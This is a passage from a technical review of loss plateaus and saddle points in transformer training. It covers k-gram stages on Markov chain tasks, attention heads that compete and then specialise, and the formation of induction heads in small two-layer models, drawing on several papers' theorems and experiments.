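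Zhao and colleagues have partly answered the question for invariant manifolds. They studied two-layer networks with one output and no bias terms, and looked for manifolds that trap gradient flow whatever the data and loss function. For sigmoid, tanh and many other smooth activation functions, they proved that all such manifolds come from symmetries of the network. Some neurons are identical on the sigmoid manifolds, while on the tanh manifolds neurons can also be silent or exact opposites.

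The theorem confirms that tanh neurons that are merely aligned have no such manifold to keep them aligned. But it excludes linear, quadratic and ReLU networks, and it doesn't cover attention. It also doesn't settle the question of fixed points, because a fixed point needs a zero gradient only on the training data, and a particular dataset could create one that the architecture alone does not.

A plateau can also end differently than it does in linear networks. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) describes a neural network trained to fit physics data on the structure of the proton. When training started from small weights, the loss plateaued once and then dropped suddenly. The network behaved like a linear one throughout the plateau, and the loss dropped when the hidden layers began to saturate, meaning that their activation functions flattened out. The paper interprets the drop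 as the network leaving the linear regime, and explicitly not as a move between two saddles of a linear network. This leaves open whether the plateau was near a fixed point of the full nonlinear network.

A low effective width on a plateau is therefore useful evidence for an inherited saddle only if the gradient is also close to zero, and a high effective width doesn't rule out other kinds of saddle.

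## Markov chain tasks, with a plateau for each shorter context

On its intermediate plateaus, a linear attention layer ignores some directions of its input. A language model could have another kind of partial solution that uses only the last few tokens of its context. Markov chains make this easy to study because each context length has a simple formula to compare with the network's predictions.

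A Markov chain generates symbols one at a time, with probabilities that depend only on the current symbol. In a higher-order chain, they depend on the last two or more symbols. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on such sequences, each generated by a new random chain. As in the regression task, the network therefore had to infer these probabilities from the sequence itself.

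### Counting with more or less context

A k-gram estimator takes the last k − 1 tokens, finds every earlier place in the same sequence where they occurred, and counts what came next. With k = 1 it ignores context and counts how often each token has appeared so far. Suppose the sequence is

A A B A A B B A A B A A

and the task is to predict the next symbol.

| Predictor | What it counts | Probability of A | Probability of B |
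|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unigram (k = 1) | all symbols: 8 A, 4 B | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Bigram (k = 2) | symbols after an earlier A: 4 A, 3 B | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Trigram (k = 3) | symbols after an earlier A A: 0 A, 3 B | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The unigram and bigram estimators give A the higher probability, while the trigram estimator gives B a probability of 1. Three observations are too few to justify that certainty. If all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the best prediction comes from adding one to each count before dividing, which gives B a probability of 0.8.

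Each estimator also has its own loss, so we can calculate the height of each possible plateau before training. For example, if a chain goes from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, three quarters of its symbols are A in the long run. In very long sequences, the uniform predictor's cross-entropy loss is 0.30 above the minimum, the unigram estimator's is 0.17 above it, and the bigram estimator reaches the minimum.

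### From unigrams to bigrams

The main experiments used two-layer transformers without feedforward layers, chains with two or three symbols, and sequences of 100 tokens. During training, Edelman and colleagues measured how far the network's predictions were from those of the uniform, unigram and bigram predictors. The network started near the uniform predictor and soon came close to the unigram one. The loss then improved only slightly for a long time before dropping a second time, as the network moved from the unigram predictor towards the bigram one. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the length of the plateau varied.

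By the end of training, the two layers had formed an induction circuit. Its second-layer head averages over all earlier matches, so Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers never did better than unigram prediction, even with about eight times as much training.

A match with the unigram predictor is informative only when that predictor differs enough from the uniform one. With eight symbols, random chains use all the symbols about equally often, so the unigram stage was visible only with longer sequences of 200 tokens. Shorter sequences still produced a plateau before the final drop, but the predictions alone weren't enough to tell whether the network had reached the uniform or the unigram solution.

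To see why the second drop takes so long, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a minimal model with two sets of weights. One set determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other, a matrix W, determines how the second layer compares the current token with what the first layer has copied. If all the entries of W are equal, for example all zero, every copied token gives the same score. Where the first layer attends then makes no difference, so its gradient is exactly zero. The first layer starts to learn only after W has begun to give matching tokens higher scores.

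They proved that this happens in order. The first gradient descent step from zero gives W a component that favours matches and leaves the first layer unchanged. In the second step, the first layer begins to favour the previous token. The second step has to be much larger than the first, which fits a fast initial phase followed by a slow one. But two steps aren't a plateau, and there is no fixed point or escape time in the proof.

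A simpler solution does not always cause a plateau. In the first version of the paper, Edelman and colleagues used a minimal model with no softmax on the first layer's position weights. The model could express the unigram solution but spent little or no time there.

Edelman and colleagues also changed the data to test whether the unigram solution delays learning. In some chains all symbols are equally common in the long run, so counting them is no better than guessing. One group of transformers trained only on these balanced chains. Another group trained on a mix in which a quarter of the sequences consisted of independent symbols, for which unigram prediction is ideal, and the rest came from balanced chains. Both groups were tested on the full range of chains after the same number of sequences from balanced chains. The second group took longer to learn, even though it had seen a third more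 data in total. This supports the idea that the unigram solution causes a delay. It is weaker evidence for a saddle, because changing the data alters every gradient in the network, not only the one along an escape direction.

The pattern extends to longer contexts. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer passed through four stages, making uniform, then unigram, then bigram, then trigram predictions.

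### Why errors cancel at a k-gram solution

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, looked for fixed points behind these stages. They proved that the gradient nearly vanishes at a k-gram solution even if the data come from a chain with a longer memory. Their starting point is a formula for the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a weight θ. It is the average, over all sequences, of

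Σₛ (p_θ(s) − p(s)) · ∂ log p_θ(s)/∂θ,

where s runs over the possible next tokens, p_θ(s) is the network's prediction and p(s) is the true probability. The first factor is the error, and the second is how sensitive the prediction is to the weight.

Suppose the current symbol is A. The next symbol is B with probability 0.8 if the previous symbol was also A, and 0.2 if the previous symbol was B. If the two cases are equally common, the bigram prediction for B is 0.5, which is 0.3 too low after AA and 0.3 too high after BA. The loss has zero slope with respect to any weight that affects the prediction equally in both cases, because changing that weight helps in one case as much as it hurts in the other. Only a weight that affects the two cases differently could lower the loss.

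The rest of the proof shows that at a k-gram solution, no weight does this to first order. The proof uses a simplified two-layer transformer in which each first-layer head attends by position alone and stores what it copies in a separate part of the vector. To compute trigrams, one head copies the previous token and another copies the token before that. The second layer then adds c to an earlier position's score for each token in its history that matches the corresponding token in the current history. When c is large, only complete matches get significant attention. At c = 10, a position with one mismatch gets about 0.00005 times the attention of a complete match. The network's prediction is then the average of the tokens at the completely matching positions, which is exactly the k-gram estimate.

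For a shorter context, the construction switches off the heads that look further back. The solution is then one that a transformer with fewer heads could also compute, like the inherited fixed points in the general account. Its gradient is small for three different reasons:

- A head that is switched off has a value matrix of zero, and the second layer ignores its output. Changing only one of these has no effect on the prediction, as with u and v at the origin of the two-weight network.
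- A head that is switched on already puts almost all its attention on one position. Small changes to its scores barely move that attention, because the softmax is saturated.
- The second layer's key matrix does affect the prediction, but in a way that depends only on the last k − 1 tokens, so the errors cancel as in the example.

The size of the gradient is then

√c · O(E‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖²) + O(T √c e^(−c)),

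where T is the length of the sequence, p̂ₖ is the k-gram estimate and pₖ is the true probability given the last k − 1 tokens. The first term is there because counts from a finite sequence are noisy. The second comes from the small amount of attention that leaks to positions that don't match, and it soon becomes negligible. For T = 100, the expression T√c e^(−c) is 0.014 at c = 10 and less than a millionth at c = 20.

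The counting noise shrinks more slowly. Varre and colleagues write that it falls exponentially with T, but their appendix proves only that the estimate converges, without giving a rate. The expected squared error of a frequency is normally inversely proportional to the number of observations. For a probability of 0.5, it is 0.05 after five matches and 0.0005 after 500. If c grows in proportion to T, as the paper assumes, the bound would shrink roughly as 1/√T. The gradient still vanishes as T goes to infinity, but it may be far from zero at ordinary sequence lengths.

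### What the gradient bound leaves open

For bigrams and longer contexts, these are only near-stationary points, because the gradient reaches zero only as both the sequence length and the weights go to infinity. They are also far from the small starting weights that most saddle-to-saddle theories assume, and the theorem doesn't show that training from small weights gets near them.

The unigram solution is an exception. In this simplified transformer, when all the first-layer value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices are zero, the network attends equally to every earlier token and so makes unigram predictions. The gradient there is exactly zero for sequences of any length, because each of these matrices affects the output only when multiplied by others that are also zero. A run with small starting weights therefore begins near this solution. This depends on fixing the second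 layer's value matrix in advance, which lets the network count tokens before it has learned anything.

The theorem describes the gradient, but it doesn't give the Hessian, a downhill direction or an estimate of how long training will stay near the k-gram solution. The existence of a longer-context solution with lower loss doesn't prove that the k-gram solution is a saddle, because a local minimum can also have a better solution elsewhere. Varre and colleagues suggest that training eventually leaves because of curvature or gradient noise, but they don't determine which.

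The saturated softmax is one of the alternatives to a saddle that the four checks are meant to rule out, but here it is part of the reason the gradient is small. If a head is slow to move its attention from the previous token to the one before that, the theorem doesn't establish whether this is because the errors of the bigram solution cancel, because the head's softmax is saturated, or both.

### The plateaus in training

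Varre and colleagues trained the simplified transformer on third-order statistics, with each symbol depending on the previous two. The sequences had 32 tokens drawn from five symbols. The first layer had two heads, and training ran for 16,384 steps with Adam. On the first plateau, both heads spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens. On the second, both attended to the previous token and the network behaved like a bigram estimator. Then one head shifted to the token two positions back, and the network became a trigram estimator.

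So both of the network's heads did the same job, whereas the main construction leaves the second head switched off. The paper covers this case with a variant in which every head copies the previous token, and argues by symmetry that the gradient vanishes there too.

These sequences were also much shorter than the theory assumes. Five symbols form 25 pairs, and a sequence of 32 tokens contains only 31 adjacent pairs, so each pair occurs little more than once on average. This makes the trigram estimate very noisy, and Varre and colleagues say it is unclear which estimator a transformer learns from sequences of finite length.

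In runs with 128 tokens, the gradient norm stayed low on the plateaus and spiked during the drops, which is better evidence for near-stationary points than the flat loss. Ordinary attention-only transformers, which add the heads' outputs together instead of storing them separately, went through similar stages. In some of these runs, one head had learned to attend to the previous token by the second plateau, while the other had not yet formed a clear pattern.

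Adding feedforward layers removed the bigram plateau. A single head learned to attend to the previous two tokens, and the network went straight from unigram to trigram prediction. The bigram statistics were just as useful as before, so their usefulness alone can't account for the plateau. Whether training plateaus at the bigram solution depends on how the architecture divides the computation among its heads.

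Theory also doesn't explain the order of learning. In these chains, the token two positions back is on average as informative as the previous one. For sequences of fixed length, Varre and colleagues describe a similar near-stationary point where the network uses only the more distant token. But in all five runs they compared, the transformer learned to use the previous token first. They conjecture that this is easier to learn because it requires a comparison with the current token, which the skip connection already supplies.

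### Heads that compete and then specialise

In a two-layer circuit, it is hard to tell which part is delaying the learning of the rest. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, by Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, uses a task that one attention layer can solve. The next token depends on the last 12 positions, which are divided into three groups of four. The rule averages the token vectors in each group and multiplies the average by that group's fixed matrix. The sum of the three results gives the scores for the next token. The matrices differ in magnitude, so the groups differ in importance, and by default the nearest group matters most.

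All sequences follow the same rule, unlike those from the random chains, so the network can store the matrices in its weights and doesn't need in-context learning. The task requires three heads because each group needs its own attention pattern and value matrix, and a head has only one of each.

The three heads started with even attention, and by step 60 all had shifted to the most important group. One had shifted to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive, because the heads all learn the same pattern, and the second cooperative, because they learn different ones.

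To check what the network was computing, the researchers trained three other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 positions. The full network's predictions approached those of the 4-position model, then the 8-position model, then the 12-position model. They also approached, in the same order, those of the exact predictors that use one, two or three groups. So at each stage the network was learning both which positions to attend to and how to use the tokens there. If it had learned the attention pattern long before the matrix, its predictions would not have matched those of a model trained on the shorter context.

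The stages still appeared in a model without layer normalisation or skip connections and with each head's query and key matrices merged into one. In linear attention, by contrast, merging those matrices left only one drop in the loss. A merged softmax head still has only one attention pattern, so it can't do this whole task alone.

### Identical heads and equal groups

The clearest intervention varied how much the heads differed. In the simplified transformer, Yüksel and colleagues set all the value matrices to zero and drew the entries of the attention matrices from the range −u to u. Learning was slower with smaller u. The case u = 0 is the run with identical heads, which never got past the first pattern.

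Three identical heads act like one head with a value matrix three times as large. The contrast with slightly different heads is good evidence of a saddle at the first pattern, with an escape direction along which the heads become different. In the sweep over u, smaller initial differences lead to longer delays. But u sets the overall size of the attention weights as well as the differences between them, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of those differences.

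They next varied how much the groups differed in importance. When each group's matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, training had three clear stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped more. With equal groups, two stages remained. The heads first learned one pattern, which depended on the random starting weights, and then learned the other two at the same time. As in linear attention, making the parts of the task equally important removed some stages but not all. The shift from competition to specialisation also appeared when they reversed the order of importance, so it doesn't depend on nearby tokens being the most useful.

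With too little training data, the network went through fewer stages. At 600 training samples, it gave most of its attention to the first two groups and very little to the third, while its value matrices began to fit the noise in the data. The version with the best validation loss was close to a model with a shorter context. A network that stops improving at a simple solution may therefore need more data, and more training steps wouldn't necessarily help.

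### The task as a tensor factorisation

The proofs are about a regression version of the task. The tokens at different positions are uncorrelated, each group has only one position, and the network predicts a vector instead of a probability distribution. Head k has a value matrix Vₖ and gives attention sₖ(j) to position j. The whole layer then multiplies the token at position j by the matrix

Pⱼ = s₁(j)V₁ + s₂(j)V₂ + s₃(j)V₃.

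If Gⱼ is the correct matrix for that position, the mean squared loss is a constant plus half the sum of the squared entries of Gⱼ − Pⱼ over all positions. The matrices Gⱼ stack into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Each head contributes the product of one matrix and one list of attention weights, and training has to build the tensor out of these products, which is called tensor factorisation.

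When the value matrices are zero and attention is uniform, each value matrix immediately receives a gradient towards the average of the correct matrices, so the network is not at a fixed point. As each value matrix grows, attention increases fastest at the most important position, which strengthens that position's part of the value matrix.

If the heads are identical and none of the other positions starts with an advantage, all three heads converge to the most important position, and each ends up with a third of the correct matrix. Yüksel and colleagues also proved that heads which start slightly apart stay close to this path for a while. If their initial difference is d, it grows at most exponentially, and the guarantee lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/d), by which point the difference could be as large as √d. For example, heads that start within 0.0001 of each other stay within 0.01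 for the guaranteed time, and starting within 0.00000001 doubles that time.

In the second phase, one head begins to learn the matrix for the second position while still attending mostly to the first. This adds an unwanted term at the first position, which the other heads have to cancel. Suppose the head has learned a component of 0.4 along the new matrix but still gives half its attention to the first position. The unwanted term is then 0.2, so each of the other two heads needs a component of −0.1. This negative component fades as the head finishes shifting its attention to the second position. Yüksel and colleagues found the same negative alignment in the simplified transformer trained on the original task, which is a more specific match than the order of the stages.

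The proof that the departing head reaches the second position also assumes that the remaining heads adjust instantly, an approximation motivated by a partial result and by simulations. It further assumes that the departing head starts with a suitable push towards the second position and never returns to the first. The paper does not prove that the competitive phase ends with the heads in such a state, so the two phases are not yet connected. The theorems about later heads have the same gap.

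Like the k-gram solutions for longer contexts, these fixed points are at infinity, because a softmax puts all its attention on one position only if its scores are infinitely far apart. When the departing head gives a small attention δ to the second position, δ grows in the simplified equations at a rate proportional to δ² times how much of the new matrix the head has learned. If δ starts at a tenth of the size and everything else is the same, the head takes about ten times as long to leave. Because the softmax is saturated, δ grows much more slowly than it would with the exponential growth at a strict saddle.

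### How the two tasks do on the four checks

For both tasks, there is good evidence of which function the network computes on each plateau. For the k-gram task, there is also a theorem about the gradient and a measurement of its norm, although the theorem holds only in a distant limit. For the three-group task, the run with identical heads shows that the network can remain at the first pattern indefinitely.

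The theories differ more in how well they predict what the model learns next. The k-gram theorem gives no escape direction, and it can't explain why the model learns to use the previous token before the one two positions back. The theory for the task with three groups predicts the order of the patterns and the negative components that appear while a head is moving, but its account of the move is conditional on where the head starts.

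Neither theory gives a tested formula for the length of a plateau. Varre and colleagues don't relate plateau length to the initialisation scale. Yüksel and colleagues show that smaller starting weights slow learning, and they prove a minimum time for which similar heads stay together, but they don't predict when the heads will separate.

The interventions also differ in how directly they test for a saddle. Making unigrams useless speeds up learning, but only by changing the task. Making the heads identical is the stronger test because it removes the differences the heads need to specialise without changing the task or the architecture. However, it applies to heads that do the same kind of work within one layer, and an induction circuit depends on heads in different layers that do different work.

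## Induction heads in small two-layer models

Researchers often use a labelling task to study how an induction circuit forms. The network reads N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0.

Labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which item. It needs an induction circuit, in which the previous-token head marks each label with its item and the induction head finds the label marked with A.

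### A plateau at two equal guesses

Singh and colleagues used images of handwritten characters as items, with two pairs per sequence and five possible labels. Their transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward layers. Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. On the plateau, the network gave about equal probability to the two labels in the prompt, so its accuracy was about 50% and its loss was ln 2, or 0.69.

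Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The trained network also handled new characters and new combinations of labels. So on the plateau, it had already learned to take its answer from the prompt, but not to match the query with the right pair.

Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, although one was enough to learn the task. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, each of the eight could learn it, but the loss dropped later than with all eight active, and at a different time for each head. Adding heads also shortens the plateaus in linear attention.

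### Supplying parts of the circuit

To find out what causes the plateau, Singh and colleagues replaced parts of the circuit with perfect versions, starting at the first training step, and let the network learn the rest. They call this clamping. They clamped activations (the vectors and attention weights the network computes for each input) rather than the network's own weights. Installing trained first-layer weights from a run with a different random start worked poorly, because that run had stored its information in directions the new second layer wasn't set up to read.

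Each of these runs used a single second-layer head.

| Part supplied | Part left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
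| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

From this they concluded that the circuit has three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. The loss plateaus while at least two parts are missing and declines smoothly when only one is missing. Holding v at 1 likewise removes the plateau in the two-weight network.

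The time each part takes to learn also depends on a different feature of the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and adding more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network.

When the other parts of the circuit are clamped during training so that they already work, the model learns copying smoothly. Copying seems to appear suddenly under the more common method, which repairs one part of the circuit in snapshots of a normal run. It appears suddenly in a normal run because its learning is held up until the other parts work.

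Another experiment gave the network an imperfect match. When the head put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one, the network learned more slowly than with a perfect match but still without the usual plateau. When the head divided its attention equally, the plateau returned, and the network eventually solved the task with its other heads. When the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Similarly, in the two-weight network, u learns smoothly when v is held at 1 or −1 but gets no gradient when v is held at 0.

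Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model that has to learn the product of three vectors. They prove that the origin is a degenerate saddle. The plateau is longest when all three vectors are left to learn, shorter when two are left, and absent when only one is left.

The proof doesn't directly apply to the transformer's plateau, because the toy model stalls at the origin, where it has learned nothing. By the time the transformer plateaus, its loss has already fallen from 1.61 to 0.69, so any saddle there must be at a partial solution. Singh and colleagues suggested a saddle but didn't test for one by measuring the gradient or looking for a fixed point.

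### Three nested steps

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied a similar task with eight pairs and 32 labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Accuracy first rose slowly from chance (1 in 32) towards 1 in 8 as the network learned to pick any label from the prompt. At that stage neither head showed a clear attention pattern. Then both patterns of the induction circuit appeared together, and accuracy jumped.

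Reddy reduced the circuit to three numbers:

- a, how strongly each label attends to the item just before it
- b, how strongly the query attends to a label marked with the same item
- c, how strongly the classifier favours the labels it receives

With N pairs and K possible labels, the loss is

log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (K − N)e^(−z′)),

where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c e^y/(e^y + 2N), y = b e^a/(e^a + N).

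The fraction e^a/(e^a + N) is the attention from a label to its own item, and y is the score that the query then gives the correct label. The classifier favors the correct label by z over another label in the prompt, and by z′ over a label that isn't in the prompt. Each step contains an exponential and feeds into the next. Reddy argues that this nesting creates a cliff in the loss, where a small change in the weights has a large effect.

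Training from a = b = c = 0 reproduces the slow phase and the abrupt drop. But if there are more labels than pairs, zero isn't a fixed point. The slope of the loss with respect to c is

−(K − N)/(K(2N + 1)),

or −0.044 for Reddy's values. The classifier improves immediately by favouring labels from the prompt, and c reaches 1 after about 23 units of time. A positive c gives b a gradient, a positive b gives a one, and each then speeds up the others.

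Zero does become a saddle when K = N. Every label then appears in every prompt, so favouring the labels in the prompt is no help, and the slope with respect to c vanishes. Near zero the loss is approximately

log N − λbc, where λ = (N − 1)/(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)).

This has the same form as the two-weight loss near its saddle, with b and c growing together at the rate λ. For eight pairs, λ is 0.0057, so if b and c start at 0.001, they take roughly 1,200 units of time to reach 1.

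The model can leave this saddle in two ways. If b and c become positive, it learns the induction circuit. If they become negative, the query attends away from the correct label and the classifier favours whichever label it receives least of, which Reddy describes as leading slowly to a worse minimum. Reddy also trained a larger model that reduced attention to a few numbers but kept the full classifier. With eight labels and eight pairs, two of six runs learned the induction solution and the other four got stuck. When there were as many labels as pairs, the full network didn't learn it reliably either.

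Partial solutions don't always delay learning. Here, learning to pick any label from the prompt trains the classifier, and improving attention can then reduce the loss. Without that partial solution, the three-number model starts at a saddle, and Reddy's larger models no longer learned the circuit reliably.

### From thousands of weights to three

Reddy chose the three numbers by reasoning about how an induction circuit works. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived them from a larger model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their items and labels are random vectors, and the network has to output the correct label's vector. The network has two attention layers and a linear output layer, with merged key and query matrices and no value matrices. Each layer stores its results separately from its inputs.

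If each vector has D entries, this model has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that when all the weights start at zero, gradient descent on the full data distribution moves them in 19 dimensions, however large D is. With D = 16, for example, the model has 7,168 weights, and 19 numbers are enough to track all of them during training.

The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items in the data in the same way produces equally likely data, so the average gradient must be unchanged by the rotation. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation, which reduces many blocks of weights to a single number each. Other blocks must be zero, and those that compare positions have at most two free numbers. The 19-dimensional set is an invariant manifold, but unlike the manifolds in the general account, it contains the full solution as well as simpler ones.

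In experiments, three of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest. They correspond to Reddy's a, b and c. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the loss curve hardly changed and the drop came slightly earlier. The other 16 numbers therefore don't help the circuit form.

### A plateau with no fixed point

For their timing results, Muşat and colleagues assumed that all item and label vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and that the query always asks about the last pair. They also prevented positions from attending to themselves. The loss then depends only on a, b, c and N. Let

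s = exp(b e^a/(e^a + 2N − 2)),

which is how many times more attention the query gives the correct label than any other token. The loss is

c²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2cs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1.

At a = b = c = 0, the two attention weights have zero gradient, but c grows at a rate of 1/N because untrained attention returns the average of everything in the prompt, which contains a little of the correct label. As the network learns to output this average, c follows 1 − e^(−t/N) toward 1. The loss falls from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which is about 0.94 for eight pairs, and then plateaus.

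On the plateau, b has a small gradient of about 1/(2N²). One factor of 1/N comes from the second layer, where the correct label is only one of the 2N tokens that the query averages. The other comes from the first layer, where the matching item makes up 1/(2N − 1) of the record attached to that label. As b grows, a gets a gradient too, and its growth makes b grow faster.

The table follows the three weights for eight pairs.

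| Time | Output weight c | Second-layer weight b | First-layer weight a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 170 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.03 |

Muşat and colleagues count a weight as emerged once it reaches ½. They proved that c emerges first, in time of order N, followed by b and then a, both in time of order N². Their measurements for different values of N agreed with this, although they used a lower threshold of 0.1 for a and b.

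By this definition the whole circuit has emerged by about time 117 in the example, when the loss is still 0.92. An attention weight of ½ barely changes where a head attends when there are 16 tokens to choose from. The loss drops later, but the N² law holds for the drop too. For large N, the equations on the plateau simplify to

db/dt = e^a/(2N²), with a = b²/2,

so b would become infinite after a time of

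2N² ∫₀^∞ e^(−b²/2) db = √(2π) N², or about 2.5N².

The loss drops at about this time. Integrating the full equations shows that the loss reaches one half at about time 160 with eight pairs and about 630 with 16, so doubling the number of pairs makes the wait roughly four times as long.

Although this looks like a saddle escape, there is no saddle at zero, where the gradient is nonzero, or at the plateau. Whenever c has its best value for the current attention weights, b is still increasing, so the three equations have no finite fixed point. The plateau is at a near-stationary point, where learning is slow because the gradient is small. The gradient there vanishes only as the number of pairs goes to infinity.

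The starting scale therefore has little effect. With eight pairs, starting all three weights at 0.01 instead of zero makes the drop come about 2% earlier, and smaller starting weights make even less difference. If zero were a saddle, weights that started exactly there would never leave it.

### Separate keys and queries bring the saddle back

The result depends on merging the key and query matrices. Suppose b is instead the product of a key weight k and a query weight q. On the plateau of the same model, they would follow

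dk/dt = q/(2N²), dq/dt = k/(2N²).

Now the solution that outputs the average is a strict saddle, because k and q have no gradient when both are zero. With eight pairs, they grow at a rate of 1/128, so dividing their starting values by ten lengthens the plateau by about 295 units of time. The plateau's length now depends on the starting scale as well as on context length, which sets the growth rate. In linear attention too, separating the key and query matrices creates saddles that the merged version doesn't have.

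*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E et al., 2024) proves a result of this kind for a two-layer transformer with separate key and query weights. The inputs are sequences of random numbers, and the target has two parts. The first copies the number two positions before the last one. Wang and colleagues call it a 4-gram because it uses only the last three tokens to predict the next. The second is the output of an induction head. Separate heads in the second layer learn the two parts.

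The network learns the local part first, in a time that doesn't grow as the starting weights shrink. The position weight responsible for it has a gradient of ordinary size from the start. The induction head, by contrast, depends on the product of its key and query weights. These start equal and remain equal, and each grows exponentially from its starting value ε. The plateau lasts for a time of order

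(1 + r)² T ln(1/ε)/w²,

where T is the length of the sequence, r is the weight of the local part relative to the induction part, and w is the value that the key and query weights must reach. Dividing ε by ten adds a fixed amount to the plateau, and doubling T roughly doubles it.

Wang and colleagues state that gradient flow has only one fixed point, the full solution, but this is true only when the key and query weights are nonzero. If both are zero, neither can grow, and the induction head averages over the sequence forever. This is another fixed point of the induction head's equations, and the exponential growth shows that it is unstable. Their result is therefore a saddle escape, although they describe the delay as a separation of time scales.

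Their theorem gives bounds of the same order for the time the induction part's loss takes to fall by 1% and by 99%, so the bounds alone don't prove that the drop is short compared with the plateau. Their simulation with ε = 0.01 and 40 tokens does show a plateau followed by a clear drop.

The proof also relies on training one layer at a time. The first layer trains alone until every position holds a perfect copy of the previous token, then stays fixed while the second layer trains. In the models of Muşat and colleagues and of Reddy, the first layer learns last, so layer-by-layer training removes one of the delays that those models explain.

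This probably explains much of the difference between a delay proportional to T and one proportional to N². If the first layer is perfect in the model of Muşat and colleagues, b starts to grow at a rate of about 1/N instead of 1/(2N²). With eight pairs, the loss then reaches one half at about time 13 instead of 160.

### When an S-curve comes from a saddle

All these plateaus have a simpler explanation that doesn't refer to saddles. If a circuit works only when all its parts are in place, each part gets only a weak gradient while the others are missing. As one part improves, the others get stronger gradients, so learning accelerates and the learning curve is S-shaped. This explanation fits the clamping experiments well.

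Whether there is also a saddle depends on whether each part is completely useless without the others or only nearly useless. If each part has no effect without the others but together they can lower the loss, as with u and v, there is a saddle where they are all zero, and training takes longer to escape it when the starting weights are smaller.

If an untrained part of the model does a little of its job, the other parts can begin to learn immediately. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the untrained first layer already gives each label some information about its item. The curve is still S-shaped, but the length of the plateau depends on how weak that information is.

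| Change | Saddle at zero | Weak gradient at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start the weights at exactly zero | The circuit never forms | The circuit forms after the usual delay |
| Divide small starting weights by ten | The plateau gets longer | Almost no change |
| Supply a missing part | The plateau gets shorter or disappears | The plateau gets shorter or disappears |

A saddle can be nearby even when the loss has a weak gradient at zero. Suppose the two-weight network computes u(v + 0.01) instead of uv, so that the second layer works slightly before training. The loss then has a gradient at u = v = 0, but the saddle has moved only to v = −0.01. Starting from zero, the network reaches half its target after about 5.3 units of time. Shrinking the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.0001 hardly changes this time, because the network starts about 0.01 from the saddle either way.

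A plateau that doesn't depend on the starting scale could therefore still be near a saddle. Ruling this out requires checking for fixed points near the training path. The three-weight model of Muşat and colleagues has none, because a label's attention to its own item reaches zero only if a goes to minus infinity, so no small shift in the weights removes the signal completely.

A real transformer may combine both kinds of delay. It has separate key and query matrices, which can create saddles, and its untrained attention spreads over the whole context, which weakens the gradients. Longer contexts could then slow the escape from a saddle, so we couldn't determine which explanation is right just by seeing the plateau lengthen with N.

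### The four checks on the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues find that, on the plateau, their network assigns equal probability to the two labels in the prompt. Identifying this function completes half of the first check, but the other half requires evidence that the gradient nearly vanishes there. The mathematical models differ on whether it does. Wang and colleagues' model has a fixed point with the induction head switched off. Reddy's has one at zero only when there are as many labels as pairs, and the three-weight model of Muşat and colleagues has none.

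Both three-weight models predict that the output improves first, then the match, and then the previous-token head. Muşat and colleagues proved this order for their model. This specific prediction comes from the relative strengths of the gradients and doesn't require an unstable direction at a fixed point. Wang and colleagues' model can't be used to test the order of the two layers, because their training procedure sets it in advance.

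Wang and colleagues predict a plateau that grows with ln(1/ε), where ε is the starting scale, while the plateau in Muşat and colleagues' work is almost independent of ε. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Reddy varied the starting scale in their transformers, so their plateaus could be of either kind.

**Interventions.** The clamping experiments are strong evidence that each part of the circuit slows the learning of the others. But supplying a perfect first layer also shortens the delay in the model of Muşat and colleagues, which has no saddle, so the experiments don't pass the fourth check. A better intervention would start the second layer's key and query matrices at exactly zero and leave every other weight as usual. Their gradients would then stay at zero, so an induction head could never form. Repeating the training with a range of small starting values for these matrices would show how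 much of the ordinary delay comes from escaping the point where they are zero.

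## Induction heads in language models

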